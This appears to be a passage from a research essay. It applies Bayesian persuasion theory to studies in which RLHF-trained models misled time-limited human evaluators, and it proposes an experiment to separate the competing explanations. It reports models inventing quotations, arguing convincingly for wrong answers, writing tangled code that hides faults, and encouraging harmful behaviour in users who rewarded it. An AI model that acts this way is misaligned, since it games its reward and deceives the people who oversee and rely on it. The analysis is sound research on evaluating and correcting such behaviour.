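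By this standard, the increases in F and error that Wen and colleagues found aren't enough to show that their evaluators reasoned badly. The training could have made the arguments less informative, which would lead even a rational evaluator to make more mistakes. An error rate higher than the evaluators could have achieved by ignoring the arguments would be stronger evidence of bad reasoning.

The 58.5% error rate after training with the task-specific reward seems to be evidence of persuasion, since tossing a coin would give 50%. If each of the 250 questions received one verdict, the 8.5-point difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. The pay also gave evaluators a reason to approve any answer they thought more likely right than wrong.

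But the evaluators didn't know which model had produced each answer. The limit applies to their average error over all the answers they couldn't tell apart, so the simplest comparison uses the average over both models. That average is 50.7% with the task-specific reward, which is above 50% by much less than its standard error of about two points, and 44.5% with the general reward.

A hypothetical example shows how a rational evaluator can do worse than chance when judging one model's answers. In the example, two models each answer correctly half the time, and their arguments are either convincing or unconvincing.

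| Source | Right answers with convincing arguments | Wrong answers with convincing arguments | Error if she approves the convincing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| System B | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Both, equally mixed | 70% | 60% | 45% |

If she can't tell the systems apart, she should approve the convincing answers, because 54% of them are right. This gives her an error rate of 60% on System B. If she knew an answer came from System B, she could cut that rate to 40% by approving only answers with unconvincing arguments.

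The question-answering experiment is therefore weaker evidence against rational judgement than the 58.5% suggests. However, 50% is a lenient limit, because the evaluators also had the passage and their own sense of which option was plausible. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, people with neither the story nor an adviser were wrong only 40% of the time on questions from the same dataset. Both averages in Wen and colleagues' experiment are higher, but the questions and the people differed, so this comparison only suggests that the arguments did harm.

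On code, the error rate averages 38.5% across the two models, slightly above the roughly 35% expected from rejecting every program. But evaluators mostly saw a balanced mix of right and wrong programs, so someone who expected half of them to be right would approve too many for the mix used in the reweighted figures.

A proper test needs a group that judges the same questions without seeing arguments, which Wen and colleagues didn't have. An earlier experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) included this comparison. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to questions from a draft of the same dataset. In one condition, the workers saw only the passage. In the second, they also saw short extracts that human writers had picked to support each answer. In the third,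 they saw the extracts and the writers' arguments for both answers.

The workers were most accurate with the extracts alone and least accurate with only the passage. The arguments had no clear effect, even though the writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they defended. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a round of counter-arguments, and people performed about as well with arguments as without them.

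These results are consistent with the rational limit, since people did no worse with the extra material than with the passage alone. The workers also had advantages over Wen and colleagues' evaluators. They saw an argument for each answer, so they could tell that one of the arguments had to be for a wrong answer, and they learned after every question whether they had been right.

### How well RLHF fits the theory

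In the theory, the sender has information that the evaluator lacks. A sender with no information would have nothing to withhold, but the sender need not know everything, because Kamenica and Gentzkow allow the hidden fact to be the result of the most informative investigation the sender could run.

The policy in the question-answering experiment may have been close to that position, because the missing story text left most questions unanswerable. It could still write a convincing argument for whichever answer it gave. If an argument is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, an evaluator who knows this should ignore it. The policy did become more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, so its input probably contained some useful clues.

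The code experiment also doesn't show whether the policy had information about which of its programs were wrong. The researchers' probe of its internal activity did little better than guessing, but they had trained the probe on a pair of texts in which an assistant says whether it is helpful. A probe trained on something so loosely related to correctness could easily miss information about whether a program is correct.

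Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see the whole passage, and an ideal reader would have needed nothing else. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a perfectly rational decision-maker who has already seen the question and the AI's answer gains nothing from an explanation that only reworks them. The evaluators needed the arguments only because they had too little time to read the passage, so lack of time had the same effect that hidden information has in the theory.

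The theory also assumes that people know how the sender chooses what to reveal. In Kamenica's (2019) *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender picks a rule, the receiver observes it, and only afterwards a particular case arises. Nobody told Wen and colleagues' evaluators how training had changed the arguments. Most chatbot users don't know this either, so they can't allow for it as the judge allows for the prosecutor's motives.

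The fixed parameters of a model trained with RLHF do correspond loosely to commitment, because once training ends, its way of producing answers doesn't change from case to case. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples in which law or custom holds the sender to a rule, such as prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused and medical journals' requirement that researchers register trials in advance. Kamenica adds that a school's grading policy works in the same way if employers know it. A trained model would work like a grading policy only if evaluators knew how often its convincing answers are wrong.

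Commitment also means that the sender reports the evidence truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender can hide results but can't fake them. Wen and colleagues' policy violated this assumption by inventing quotations, and evaluators had little time to check them against the passage.

Later papers relax the assumption in ways that resemble other AI practices. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses which result to disclose. The receiver can still end up with the same beliefs as in the original theory, because she takes that choice into account. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the receiver suspects the sender of running further investigations without disclosing them, which makes the sender less credible. Readers have a similar reason for suspicion when a developer generates 16 arguments and shows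 only the most convincing one, but only if they know about the other 15.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other form of communication with the same receiver, so weaker commitment can't explain errors above the rational limit. If evaluators approve more wrong answers than that limit, they must be misreading the messages or misjudging how the sender produces them.

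The theory fits RLHF least well in what training optimises. In the theory, the sender has to limit how many wrong answers it labels "good", because an evaluator who knows that too many carry the label will stop approving answers that have it. In their version of RLHF, Wen and colleagues built the reward before training the policy and didn't update it as the policy changed, so a convincing argument earned the same reward no matter how many wrong answers were argued for convincingly. In the worked case, this would be like rewarding the sender for labelling all 100 answers "good". An evaluator who knew about this would reject every answer, but one who still trusted the label would approve them all.

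*The Compliance Gap* claims that RLHF shapes a system's output into the best possible signal for persuading a rational reader. Both the training method and the results cast doubt on this claim. RLHF trains a system to produce outputs that score well with a reward model, which may react very differently from a reader who knows how the system was trained. A sender using the best persuasion rule would get every right answer approved, but Wen and colleagues' training seems to have done little to raise acceptance of right answers.

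### Other reasons for accepting wrong answers

The best evidence that arguments persuaded evaluators comes from the questions that both models got wrong, because only the argument could differ between the models on those questions. Evaluators' comments about what convinced them also support this.

The programs came with no argument, so their errors may simply have been harder to find. Passing a few tests is evidence that a program works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong programs also pass. Suppose 35% of programs are correct and all of these pass an evaluator's tests. If 20% of the wrong programs also pass, a program that passes is 73% likely to be correct, and she should approve it. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to 60%, a program that passes is only 47% likely to be correct, and she should reject it. An evaluator who doesn't know about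 the change will keep approving programs that pass, as was reasonable before the training.

Tangled code could raise acceptance in another way. Evaluators who can't follow a program have to rely on their own tests, even when the program has a fault that would be obvious in a clearer version.

The mere presence of an explanation can also raise trust. People may expect a system that gives reasons to know more than one that doesn't. Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers fits this account. In that experiment, the researchers attached explanations to right and wrong answers equally often, so the presence of an explanation didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

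The time limit can't explain the increase in errors by itself, because evaluators had the same limit before and after training. It could still make the arguments more persuasive, because an invented quotation is most convincing to someone who doesn't have time to look for it in the story. Slightly more time may not help much, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy in pilot tests by Parrish and colleagues. But even two minutes is short for a long story, so these tests don't show what would happen if people could read all of it.

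Comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers helps distinguish these accounts. If people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence, they should accept more of both. Several of the explanation experiments found roughly this. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose mainly for wrong answers, as we would expect if faults in the arguments or programs had become harder to see.

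Even so, the pattern isn't enough to identify the cause, because it depends on what people knew before. In the worked case, the sender's best rule leads people to approve all the right answers and 42.9% of the wrong ones. That is more of both than if the sender revealed nothing, which can look like a general increase in trust. But compared with revealing everything, the rule raises acceptance only of wrong answers, which can look like a selective increase in error.

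### Misleading people without intending to

Neither pattern shows that a model intended to deceive anyone. The "unintended" in U-Sophistry means only that the developers did not intend the behavior, and it leaves open whether the model had any aim. A model intends to deceive, in the ordinary sense, if it has information that its answer is wrong and gives a particular argument because that argument will make someone believe the answer.

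Training can make a model's answers more persuasive even if the model has no aim to persuade. If arguments with confident statistics score higher, training makes them more common, whether or not the model represents what the evaluator believes. No reader took part in the training on code.

The explanation experiments are even weaker evidence of intent. In several of them, the researchers wrote or requested the misleading explanations, so the results show how people react to such explanations but not whether a model would give one without being asked.

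People can be misled without being told a lie. The prosecutor in the theory reports every result truthfully and still gets innocent people convicted, because he designed the investigation to leave some doubt. A policy that invents a quotation does make a false statement, but it may have no information about whether its answer is right.

Comparing a model's behaviour in different circumstances would give better evidence of intent. For example, a model might defend a wrong answer when it gains from approval but give the right one otherwise, or invent quotations only for readers who can't check them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users came closer to providing such evidence, because it encouraged harmful behaviour only in users who rewarded it. But training on those users' ratings could have produced that pattern without any aim to deceive.

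The remedy depends on whether a policy that argues for a wrong answer has the right one. If it does, developers need a way to make it report that answer. If it doesn't, they need to give it the information or reward it for answering "I don't know."

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to keep the answer the same while varying the argument and what evaluators knew about the training. They could use questions with two options and have the models from before and after training each argue for both. Wen and colleagues' models usually began by naming the answer, so researchers could supply that opening and let the model continue. This would produce arguments for right and wrong answers from both models, although a model might argue differently for an answer it hadn't chosen.

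Each evaluator would see the passage and one answer, with no argument, the initial model's argument or the trained model's argument. Half the evaluators would get no further information. The other half would learn which model had written each argument and how it had been trained, and would practise on examples with feedback. From this practice they could learn how often a convincing argument from each model supports a wrong answer, whereas a general warning might only make them more suspicious of every answer.

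The researchers would then measure T and F separately in every group. The accounts make different predictions.

| Account | Without information about training | With information about training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators misjudge the arguments even when they know how training changed them | Trained model's arguments raise F more than T | F stays high |
| Evaluators judge well but don't know how training changed the arguments | Trained model's arguments raise F more than T | Error falls to the no-argument level or lower |
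| Any argument looks like a sign of competence | Both models' arguments raise T and F by similar amounts | T and F fall together |

The researchers could test the effect of limited time by giving some evaluators a tool that marks which quotations come from the passage, and giving others an hour to read the passage. If the trained model's arguments then lost their advantage, that would mean they had depended on evaluators being unable to check them.

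The experiment would have to be large. If F is near 50%, a standard 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires about 400 verdicts on wrong answers in each group. Testing three kinds of argument at two levels of information takes six groups, so the experiment would need 2,400 verdicts on wrong answers and another 2,400 on right ones. At three minutes each, they would take about 240 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. It would need even more verdicts if the same people made repeated judgements.

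Programs have no argument to vary, so a version of the experiment for code would change their readability instead. Researchers could rewrite the trained model's tangled programs as short, clearly named functions that behave identically, faults included. If evaluators caught many more of the faults in the rewritten programs, poor readability would explain much of the effect. If they caught about the same number, the more likely cause would be faults that the evaluators' own simple tests don't reach.
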